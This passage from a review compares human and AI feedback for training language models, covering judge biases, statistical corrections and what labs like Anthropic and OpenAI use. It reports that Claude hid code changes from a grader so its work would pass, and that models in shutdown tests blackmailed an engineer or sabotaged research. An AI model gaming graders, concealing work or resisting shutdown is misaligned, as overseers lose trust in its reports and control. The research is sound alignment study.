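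The human judgments used as the standard are also inconsistent. Before the discussions, and with no filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues' analysis of the discussions attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 23% to different expectations about how the research would turn out. The 77% therefore applies to comparisons chosen for being clear, and a judge would have much less human agreement to match on the rest.

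A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people and models both had too few resources to give a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the published schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little and apparently could not search the web. More time might raise the scores of both people and models, but there is no reason to expect equal gains.

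The result also does not extend to research judgment in general. Choosing between finished proposals is only one part of research, so a developer has to test a judge on the task it will rate.

### How well the remedies work

Judging each pair of answers in both orders takes only two calls and stops the judge from favouring one position overall, but it does not make the judge better at picking the stronger answer. In *TASTE*, the models whose probabilities moved most after a swap tended to be the least accurate, even though their scores already averaged both orders. A developer can measure this movement without human labels and use it as a warning sign of an inaccurate judge.

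Length corrections are less satisfactory. The regression that Lee and colleagues used adjusts the reported win rate but doesn't change the policy. They suggest it would be more principled to add a term to the training loss that keeps the policies' answers similar in length. Song also mentions normalising a judge's scores for length. Any such correction risks penalising an answer that needs to be longer.

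A rubric can help an AI judge by supplying the experts' criteria. On *TASTE*, Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' rubric and 60% with it. But telling the models not to focus on the original question did not work well. Deleting the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, removing information that a judge does not need seems safer than telling the judge to ignore it. This is also a reason to hide the names of the models that wrote the answers.

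Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the rubric raised accuracy from 59% to 66% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 but lowered it from 51% to 41% for Anthropic's Opus 5. In their justifications, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Asking a judge to reason before choosing has brought small gains in older models. With Lee and colleagues' basic prompt, it raised agreement with people from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful dialogue and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmless dialogue. With their more detailed prompt, the gains on these tasks nearly disappeared. Developers now train frontier models to reason at length, but on *TASTE*, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

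Using several judges reduces errors to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs, their majority is wrong on about 10% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they are all wrong on the same pairs. Asking one judge many times has the same limitation. Song describes mixed panels, a senior judge that settles conflicts, and debates in which judges criticise one another's evaluations. Judges from different model families are likely to work better than copies of one model, but they may still share errors because they have all learned from much the same human writing.

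For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still consider the gold standard to be human experts with careful training and strict rating policies.

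## How can a few human labels be combined with many AI labels?

The simplest way to use both kinds of label is to put them in one dataset. Lee and colleagues tried this with Reddit summaries, training a new reward model on human labels and PaLM 2 Large's labels together. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. In direct comparisons with the human-label policy, the mixed-label policy won 48% of the time. Neither difference was significant, and adjusting for length did not help the mixed-label policy (61% against 67%).

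This experiment tested only one way of mixing the labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer could train on AI labels first and then collect human labels on the improved model's answers, or could use far more AI labels than human ones because AI labels are much cheaper. But adding more AI labels reduces only the random error in them, not the systematic error.

### Noise and systematic error

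Liu, Shi and Sun treat an AI judge's probability of preferring answer A as a proxy for the probability that people prefer it. Human labels are scarce and noisy, while AI labels are plentiful but share any consistent error the judge makes.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. The true figure is 50%, but an AI judge picks the longer answer 62% of the time.

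| Labels used | Estimate centres on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 AI | 62% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 AI | 62% | 0.05 points |
| 400 human and 10,000 AI, pooled | 61.5% | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 AI, corrected with 400 human | 50% | 2.2 points |

A million AI labels give a very precise wrong answer, and pooling barely moves it because the human labels are outnumbered.

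For the correction in the last row, the judge also labels the 400 pairs that people have labelled. Suppose that on 16% of these pairs only the judge picks the longer answer, and on 4% only the person does. The judge then overstates the preference for longer answers by 12 points, and subtracting 12 from 62 gives the right answer, 50%. Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction for decades.

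The correction removes the bias, but the developer has to estimate the 12-point gap from only 400 pairs, so that estimate is noisy. In this example, the 10,000 AI labels are worth only about 110 extra human labels. If the judge and people disagreed on 25% of pairs instead of 20%, with the same 12-point bias, the AI labels would add almost nothing. If they disagreed on only 5%, equally often in each direction, the AI labels would be worth nearly 1,300 human labels. The judges in the earlier experiments commonly disagreed with people on 20–25% of pairs.

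### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to DPO. Their corrected loss is

L(AI labels, AI-labelled pairs) − [L(AI labels, human-labelled pairs) − L(human labels, human-labelled pairs)],

where L is the average DPO loss. The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss.

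The human-labelled answers may come from an older dataset and a different model, so each human-labelled pair also gets a weight. The weight is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in the pair. Each ratio is the answer's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones.

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy that DPO could learn from people's true preferences. Under their stronger conditions, the limit is proportional to

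√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights).

Here N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, ν the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and v a measure of how complex the set of possible policies is. Extra AI labels shrink only the first term. Halving the middle term requires four times as many human labels or a judge that disagrees with people a quarter as often.

The proof rests on assumptions that can fail in practice:

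- Both sets of labels must cover the same distribution of prompts. If people label everyday questions and the judge labels programming questions, the human labels reveal nothing about the judge's errors on code.
- The human-labelled data must include the kinds of answer that the AI-labelled data contains. If a style makes up 10% of the AI-labelled answers but 1% of the human-labelled ones, a human-labelled pair with two such answers gets a weight of about 100, and a few labels can dominate the correction. If the style never appears in the human data, no weight can fix the problem.
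- People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the ideal policy must be one that the network can represent. Preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, break the formula. Xia and colleagues offer a second method, DIPO, that estimates preference probabilities without it.
- The human labels must be independent draws from the preferences that the developer wants to recover. A few raters who label thousands of pairs each, and share a habit, do not provide that.

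The limit also contains a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the lowest probability that the starting model gives to any answer. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, which would make this factor about 10³⁰ or more. For real text, the theorem therefore describes how the loss falls as labels accumulate but gives no useful estimate of how large the loss is.

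To test the method, Xia and colleagues built known biases into their judges. One favoured the first answer in close cases, another favoured longer summaries, and a third favoured text to which it assigned high probability. These judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63–67% of the time. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table gives win rates against a fixed set of comparison answers for each task.

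| Task | Mixed labels | Mixed labels, corrected | Trusted labels only, for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. However, the trusted labels came from models rather than people. A sentiment classifier labeled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the other tasks and judged the results. When a GPT model judged instead, the gains on summaries and dialogue were somewhat smaller. The main comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the trusted 20%, so they show that correction works better than plain mixing, but not whether adding the AI labels helped.

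### Sending each pair to the right rater

Statistical correction works best when people label a random sample. A developer can instead try to use human labels where they will help most. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that sends each pair to a person or a model, depending on how much a human label is predicted to help.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe a general version of the problem, in which an algorithm scores every combination of pair and rater and chooses the most informative. A common model gives each rater j a reliability kⱼ:

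P(rater j picks A) = σ(kⱼ × (r(A) − r(B))).

A label gives kⱼ² × p(1 − p) units of information about the reward difference, where p is the probability above. When the reward difference is 0.8, a rater with a reliability of 2 provides about 2.6 times as much information as one with a reliability of 1, and by this measure is worth up to 2.6 times the price.

This model is a poor guide to choosing between people and a judge, because it allows for noisy raters but not for consistently wrong ones. Under the model, any rater with a positive kⱼ picks the better answer more than half the time, so a judge that always prefers a longer, worse answer would look highly reliable. Deciding well which pairs to send to people requires predicting where the judge will be wrong, and that requires some pairs labelled by both.

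A simpler rule for a fixed budget is to label pairs whose predicted rewards are close. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reports better results from doing this, and from spending more of the budget in early rounds. But the experiments used a program instead of human raters and gave every label the same cost. Close pairs probably take people longer and produce noisier labels.

### Correcting the labels most likely to be wrong

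RLTHF, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, starts with AI labels for everything and asks people to correct a small share of them. It runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. For each pair, the researchers subtract the reward of the labelled loser from that of the labelled winner. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A difference near or below zero suggests a mistake.
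3. The researchers reverse the labels with the most negative differences automatically. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look safest. The process then returns to step 2.

To save human effort, Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to relabel the full dataset. On Anthropic's dialogue data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

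RLTHF's choice of pairs for humans to label worked better than random choice. After DPO training, the RLTHF model beat the SFT model 58.1% of the time on dialogue, compared with 52.5% for a model with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. On summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 59.8%. In a separate test that began with GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Five rounds with human labels, but without the repetition and filtering in step 4, reached 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

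These results probably overstate how well the method works. When the algorithm requested a human label, it received an existing one from a dataset that the researchers had already cleaned with a reward model. That cleaning made the labels easier for another reward model to learn. With ordinary human labels, 6–7% might not be enough.

RLTHF can also miss mistakes that the judge makes consistently, because it detects labels that conflict with the judge's other labels. If a judge always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the wrong labels get large positive differences. They then look safe, and people may never see them. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the safest-looking labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 dialogue pairs. This check would expose a judge that had misunderstood the task. But if the judge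 were wrong on 3% of those pairs, people would find about five errors and might reasonably ignore them.

A developer cannot use RLTHF's human labels directly in the correction from Xia and colleagues. In RLTHF, people label pairs where the judge is unusually likely to be wrong, so those pairs would exaggerate the judge's overall error. To use them, the developer would have to give every pair some chance of selection, record that chance and weight the labels accordingly.

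### Checking a small set and extending it

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked on a much larger scale, with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. In eight rounds, human annotators checked some pairs, while language models labelled others using up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then retrieved new pairs similar to those it had predicted wrongly or with less confidence. They retrieved eight for a wrong prediction and three for a correct prediction with a probability of 0.7.

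In the next stage, which involved no people, the researchers trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They used it with their best reward model and the language-model judges to filter the remaining millions of pairs, and kept 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the kept pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

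The gain did not come from volume alone, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an early version of the project gave no improvement over the small starting dataset. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompts gave a score 0.9 points higher than plain AI labelling.

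How people checked the pairs mattered as much. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points for annotators who also had model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points for those who could use search engines and other AI models as well. The three conditions used different pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the unaided annotators may have added nothing.

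Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000–3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests roughly 100,000 in total. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. A small, carefully checked set of labels can improve a very large one, but these benchmarks test reward models, and a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict the quality of the chat model trained with it.

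### When the human label is wrong

All these methods treat the human label as the target and count any difference from it as the AI judge's error. A common assumption behind this is that each human label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) questions that assumption.

The subtraction at the start of this section shows what happens when people make consistent mistakes. Suppose that, for every question in a set, raters compare a plain, correct answer with a persuasive, false one.

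| People choose the falsehood | Judge chooses it | Estimated judge error | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | +30 points | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 40% | 10% | −30 points | 40% |

In the top row, the correction removes most of the problem. In the middle row, people and the judge share the error, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal it. In the bottom row, the judge was mostly right, and the correction makes its labels worse. Targeted correction has the same weakness, since a person fooled by a falsehood will overwrite a correct AI label.

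Improving the human labels can solve this, but just adding more does not. In the Skywork project, annotators without AI tools matched the final human-checked labels on only 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The people who produced those final labels had used such tools, so the comparison favours tool-assisted work, but it also shows how much human labels depend on the conditions under which people work.

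Strict checking has a drawback when no answer is objectively right. Liu and colleagues told annotators to follow set criteria for each pair, prioritized uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs that annotators could not decide. They acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. A reward model trained on such data can look more accurate partly because the hardest disagreements have been removed.

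For factual questions, a developer could get the trusted labels from specialists or from questions with known answers. The arithmetic does not require them to come from ordinary raters, and Xia and colleagues used a language model to supply them in their own experiments. A developer who uses the trusted labels only to measure and correct a judge does not need one for every pair.

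## Which feedback do the laboratories use?

OpenAI and Anthropic now both document using human and AI feedback, and they differ more clearly in the criteria they give the model that judges responses. The common shorthand that OpenAI trains on human feedback and Anthropic on AI feedback fits 2022 fairly well, when OpenAI built InstructGPT on contractors' rankings and Anthropic published Constitutional AI. But even in Constitutional AI, people supplied every helpfulness label, and by 2023 OpenAI was using language models to grade safety behaviour.

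### Anthropic: from labels to a constitution

Anthropic's researchers doubted early on that human raters were enough. Their 2022 paper on training with human preferences, quoted by Lambert, left honesty aside because "techniques other than pure human feedback may be more efficient and effective".

With Claude 3, the company extended AI feedback from harm to personality. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes the method, called character training:

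1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
2. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values.
3. With the traits in view, Claude writes several answers to each message.
4. Claude ranks its own answers by how well they fit the traits.
5. A preference model, which is Anthropic's term for a reward model, trains on the rankings.

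The model writes the prompts, the answers and the rankings, with no labels from crowdworkers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* quotes Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality, calling this method Constitutional AI "without any human data". People still choose the personality traits, and researchers check how each one changes the model's behaviour.

The trait quoted above targets sycophancy, but Anthropic's post includes no test of whether training on it worked. The ranking step may also have a weakness, because Claude judges how well an answer fits a trait and might favor one that claims to be open-minded over one that shows open-mindedness without mentioning it.

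In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this constitution to produce training data: material that teaches it the document's contents, conversations where the document might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers.

Askell explains the procedure in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), a podcast on AI and law. For supervised fine-tuning, the model generates a relevant conversation, reads the full constitution and reasons carefully about what response would fit it. For reinforcement learning, the model receives the constitution and a couple of answers. It reasons about which answer fits the constitution better, and its judgment becomes the reward.

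In Constitutional AI, the judge model was given one short principle per comparison. The new constitution has more than 20,000 words, or roughly 27,000 tokens. That is about thirty times the length of the prompts in Lee and colleagues' cost estimate, although a developer can save much of the computation by processing the unchanging text once. Askell justifies the length by arguing that capable models benefit from context, much as new employees do. She expects the document could shrink as models come to understand its goals.

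In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why they mostly describe values and considerations instead of rules. They believe that even narrow training can change a model's general picture of itself. For example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. They concede that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous requests.

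The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has not said how much of the reward comes from it.

### Where people still rate Claude

Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, show that it still uses human comparisons. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its methods. The training data included material from data-labelling services and paid contractors.

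Later cards give less detail. The training sections of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 name neither method. But all three cards state that crowd workers help to improve the models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means choosing between answers. The cards do not give the number of labels, their subjects or their weight relative to Claude's own rankings.

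Users also provide feedback. Anthropic (2026) lists data from user feedback and bug reports among the possible training sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in its model summaries. It does not explain whether it ever uses a user's rating as a reward, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update.

The same summaries contain an example of a policy exploiting an automatic grader. In some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the grader so that its work would pass. Anthropic later gave its models records of these sessions and asked for a summary in a prompt that did not mention the changes. Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them 96.2% of the time. This is reassuring about the finished model's honesty when asked, but it does not show how often training rewarded the concealment.

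### Does training on a constitution carry over?

A constitution is useful only if its effects reach situations outside the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after the Claude 4 models did badly in tests of fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model facing shutdown can blackmail an engineer; in the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

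The vast majority of the data Anthropic used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data, with no examples of the model using tools. To explain the model's bad behaviour, the researchers considered whether this training had rewarded it, whether other training had generalised badly, or whether safety training had left a gap. They favour the last explanation. On this view, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

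The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across the three tests.

| Extra training examples | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Claude resists and discusses its ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
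| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action about 10,000 times in closely matching scenarios helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. To get answers that included reasons, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction, such as to weigh its ethical duties openly, and removed the instruction before training.

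The advice examples in the last row look least like the test, because the user, not the model, has the dilemma and the model only talks. To create them, Claude drafted a scenario based on one section of the constitution, revised it, and wrote an answer after being told to follow the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer. The misalignment rate was 19% without this final rewrite, barely better than with no extra training, and 2% without the scenario revision.

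Training on the matching scenarios also made the test less informative, because it lowered the score on the test without reducing misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure.

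In another set of experiments, before chat training began, researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Teaching the same facts through chat-style questions and answers produced poorer recall. In runs with a small model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

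Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even less well than the filter behind the 15% result. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in such scenarios. A rater that is reliable for chat can fail when the model starts to act on its own, and this risk applies to both human and AI labels.

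Models wrote nearly all of the new data in these experiments, so the results do not compare human with AI feedback. Nobody tested whether people could have written equally good advice. The researchers worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. They do not fully understand why the documents work, and they cannot rule out bad behaviour that their tests miss. Their results still suggest that the content of the examples matters a great deal before any rater compares two answers.

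### OpenAI: rules for a grader

OpenAI added AI feedback to RLHF with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models", which were GPT-4 classifiers. Each used a rubric written by people to sort an answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or an answer with forbidden content. Based on these categories, GPT-4 earned extra reward during RLHF for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

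Mu and colleagues developed the idea into their rule-based rewards, which add a safety score to a helpfulness reward learned from human comparisons. The method has five steps:

1. **Write the policy.** People decide which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. In the experiments, it should refuse briefly, refuse with empathy (for instance when a user asks about methods of self-harm) or comply.
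2. **Break it into propositions.** Each is a statement about an answer that is either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user".
3. **Tune the grader.** Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the grader's prompts until its verdicts matched theirs well. The grader outputs the probability that each proposition is true.
4. **Fit the weights.** A model writes answers of known quality to each prompt, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The researchers choose weights that make the total reward rank these answers correctly.
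5. **Train the policy.** Reinforcement learning uses the sum of both scores.

The total reward is

r_total(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y),

where r is the helpfulness reward, φᵢ is usually the probability that proposition i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose that a user asks for criminal advice and that the weights are +1.0 for refusing, −0.8 for judging the user and −1.5 for complying. The numbers in the table are invented.

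| Answer | Refuses | Judges the user | Complies | Helpfulness reward | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Criminal advice | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.50 | −1.44 | 0.06 |

The helpfulness reward alone would favour the criminal advice and slightly favour scolding over politeness. The rules reverse both preferences. They also put the safety score directly into training, so the policy doesn't have to be learned by a reward model from labelled examples, which might lose some of its detail.

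The quality of AI feedback depends on the grader's ability. On the 518 labelled answers, the largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly, the next size down 75%, and the smallest 44%, worse than tossing a coin. A model without safety training made the best grader because it identified forbidden content more precisely.

### Deliberative alignment

Rule-based rewards teach a model which answers score well without showing it the policy itself. By contrast, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI taught the text of its safety policies to its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

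1. A reasoning model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt together with the relevant part of the policy. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
2. A judge model, which can also see the policy, scores the results. The developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining chains of thought and answers. The model therefore has to learn to recall the policy without seeing it.
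4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy. It does not see the chain of thought at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

People write the policy, but no one has to write or label the answers. Step 3 uses the same technique as Anthropic's advice examples, in which a model writes with helpful instructions in its prompt and is then trained on what it wrote, without the instructions. Meta had used a simple form of this in Llama 2, with an instruction to be safe and responsible.

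By 2025, OpenAI was combining many rewards. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it first fine-tunes on ideal answers written "by humans or existing models", then uses reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with its Model Spec, a public document about intended behaviour. The company does not specify which signals come from people or how it weights them.

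### Detailed rules or broad judgment

The two companies' approaches rest on different views of what a judge model can do. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. They found that models were more accurate when asked about one specific property than when asked to rate an answer against a long policy. Anthropic now has models do almost exactly the latter, using a document of more than 20,000 words.

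Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since Mu and colleagues used models at least two years older than those Askell describes. The goals also differ, since the wisdom of advice can't be judged with a yes-or-no question the way the presence of an apology in a refusal can. Deliberative alignment, in which a judge applies whole passages of policy, is closer to Anthropic's method than the rule-based rewards were.

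The practical difference is how easily a developer can check the judge. A few hundred labelled answers can show whether a grader recognises a scolding tone. Checking whether a judge correctly picks the answer "more in accordance with the constitution" requires people who agree on what the constitution implies. Askell says Anthropic can check for violations of the constitution's few firm lines, but beyond these it has to steer the model towards the constitution's values during training. She suggests building up worked examples of difficult decisions, something like case law. These would give people and judge models a shared standard and bring Anthropic's approach a little closer to detailed rules.

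### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google's documents also describe a mixture of human and AI feedback. Its first Gemini report (2023) describes a procedure loosely based on Constitutional AI, in which a model used Google's content policies to revise answers and choose between them. The *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback". A reward model trained on human preferences gives one score, and the critic, a language model with a written rubric, gives another. The report does not give the balance between them.

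Meta relied more on people, at least until 2024. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million human comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose between two answers, recorded how strong their preference was, and could edit the one they preferred. An edited answer ranked above both originals. Meta trained the model on these labels with DPO over several rounds and used other language models to help filter the data. It published much less about Llama 4's training in 2025.

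### Developers of open-weight models

Developers who release their models' weights often publish more about training, and most of them rely heavily on AI feedback. For *Tülu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and turned the ratings into preference pairs. It then trained the model with verifiable rewards on mathematics and precise instructions. For the reasoning version of its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute built the preference pairs without a rater, by matching answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a very small one and assuming that the large model's were better.

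The *DeepSeek-V3* report (2024) describes training with automatic checks and a reward model. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek-V3 also votes on answers itself, an approach the company links to Constitutional AI. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 produced helpfulness labels by comparing pairs of answers several times in varied order. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

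Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) evaluates its own answers. One copy of the model writes answers, and another compares them in pairs using three kinds of rubric: general values such as clarity, rules against known tricks, and criteria that people wrote for particular tasks. The rules forbid opening with praise for the user and explaining why the answer is good, since either might bias the judge. Moonshot also keeps training the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that this improves its judgment on other tasks. The company acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, a preference for confidence that Hosking and colleagues also found in people.

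Alibaba's *Qwen3* report (2025) lists three sources of reward for general tasks: automatic rules, a judge model that compares an answer with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model scores answers to questions that have no reference answer, so training still depends on human preferences where correctness is hardest to define.

All of these developers except Meta either combined human and AI judgment or used mostly AI judgment. But the documents date from 2023 to 2025, and several of the companies have since released models whose training may differ.

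### The documented choices and the reasons for them

| Developer | Source of helpfulness signal | Source of safety signal | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People in 2022; people and AI by 2025; Claude's rankings under the constitution in 2026 | AI labels from 2022; later the constitution, with some human safety evaluation | 2022–2026 |
| OpenAI | Human comparisons; later a mix that includes user ratings | Human labels at first; model graders with written rules or policies from 2023 | 2022–2025 |
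| Google DeepMind | Human preferences and a model critic | Human preferences and models applying written policies | 2023–2025 |
| Meta | Human comparisons | Human comparisons | 2023–2024 |
| Allen Institute for AI | GPT-4o ratings and automatic checks | Mainly example answers | 2024 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3's judgments and automatic checks | Labels applied under safety guidelines | 2024–2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2's judgments under rubrics, and automatic checks | A judge model with rubrics | 2025 |
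| Alibaba | Human preferences, a judge model and automatic checks | No separate signal described | 2025 |

Cost and speed are the reasons developers state most plainly. Mu and colleagues point out that a safety policy changes as models improve and users find new uses for them, and that each change can make human labels obsolete. With rule-based rewards, a developer can instead edit the grader's prompt and refit the weights. The researchers labelled only 518 answers, while a typical reward model is trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

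In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A judge model could easily make the same mistake. But a written rule is easier to correct, because developers can add one sentence instead of finding and redoing all the affected labels.

Human safety labelling also requires people to read harmful text. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that follow its wellness standards for crowd workers, but the workers are still exposed to the text. A model grader can take over much of the routine reading, but people still do some of it. Anthropic's crowd workers carry out adversarial testing, and OpenAI's researchers labelled their 518 answers by hand.

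The need for expertise favours AI feedback, because few specialists have time to compare thousands of answers, but they can help to write the criteria once. Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and from earlier Claude models, and Askell says that her colleagues consult specialists when they are unsure how Claude should behave in a particular field. This works only if the AI judge applies the criteria as the experts would, and the results on research proposals show that it may not.

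Contract terms limit which judge a developer can use. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's statement that "using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service". The statement does not mention preference labels, but it would seem to cover training a rival chat model on Claude's ratings. Anthropic also announced safeguards that make Claude less effective at some work on frontier language models. A laboratory that wants AI feedback without depending on a competitor therefore has a strong reason to use its own model as the judge, even though a judge from another model family would be less likely to share the mistakes of the model being trained.

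## Does tuning make models reason more like biased humans?

Preference labels come from people or from models trained on human text, so tuning could pass on human habits of reasoning along with human tastes. Many of these habits are cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logic, probability theory or consistent choice. Unlike sycophancy, these biases don't depend on what the user believes, and it is less obvious how a model would learn them from preference labels.

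### How a psychology experiment becomes a model test

Psychologists often detect a bias by asking two groups of people nearly the same question. The control version is neutral, and the treatment version adds something that should not affect the answer. Any consistent difference between the groups' answers is the bias.

A language model can answer both versions. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted three classic experiments in this way, filling templates with different products, prices and prizes to produce about 7,800 prompts. In each test they named a target option, which a biased person would choose more often in the treatment version. The bias score is

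share of treatment prompts where the model picks the target − share of control prompts where it does.

If a model picks the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts, its score is 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model's choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

The decoy effect occurs when adding an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. One control prompt offers a phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another for $350 with a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. The treatment version adds a phone that is both more expensive and worse than the $350 one, such as one at $440 with a rating of 50. People then choose the $350 phone more often, although the new phone gives them no reason to. If a model's share of choices for the $350 phone rises from 40% to 55%, its score is 0.15.

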